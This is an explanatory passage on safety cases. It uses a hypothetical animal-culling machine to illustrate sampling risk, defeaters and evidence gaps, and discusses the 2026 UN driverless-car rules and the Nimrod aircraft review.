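Sampling too few actions is another risk. If 5% of the carcasses are protected animals, a ranger who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance of finding none. The ranger must check 59 to reduce that chance to 5%. If the whole cull has fewer than 100 carcasses, the ranger should check them all.

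### The argument that a system is safe enough

A safety case for the culling machine might include the claim that on this plot, from May to September and with this software version, the machine will kill no more than one in 500 of the protected animals it meets. The evidence would be trials of the classifier, tests of the gate on animals the classifier had misjudged, measurements of position error and the carcass records. Setting out the argument makes gaps easier to find. For example, if all the trial photographs were taken in daylight, they would not support a claim about a machine that works at night.

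Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for driverless cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for these cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor their cars in service and install data recorders. The January draft also required a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* said they would take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted the same text under two treaties, which may explain the different dates.

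The draft did not set a single performance figure that every car must reach, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the case. A fixed figure would be easier to enforce, but for very rare accidents nobody could verify it before release. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) finds no standard method for constructing cases, so reviewers may also find them hard to compare.

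A more serious criticism is that people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise and left many hazards unresolved.

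Supporters of safety cases have responded by requiring the people writing them to look for reasons why the argument might be wrong, called defeaters. Salako and Muhammad describe a newer approach, Assurance 2.0, that makes defeaters an explicit part of the case. A defeater for the culling machine might be that foxes carry off the smaller carcasses before the ranger arrives, which would make the checked precision too high. The operator could test this by putting out marked carcasses in the evening and counting how many remain in the morning. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.
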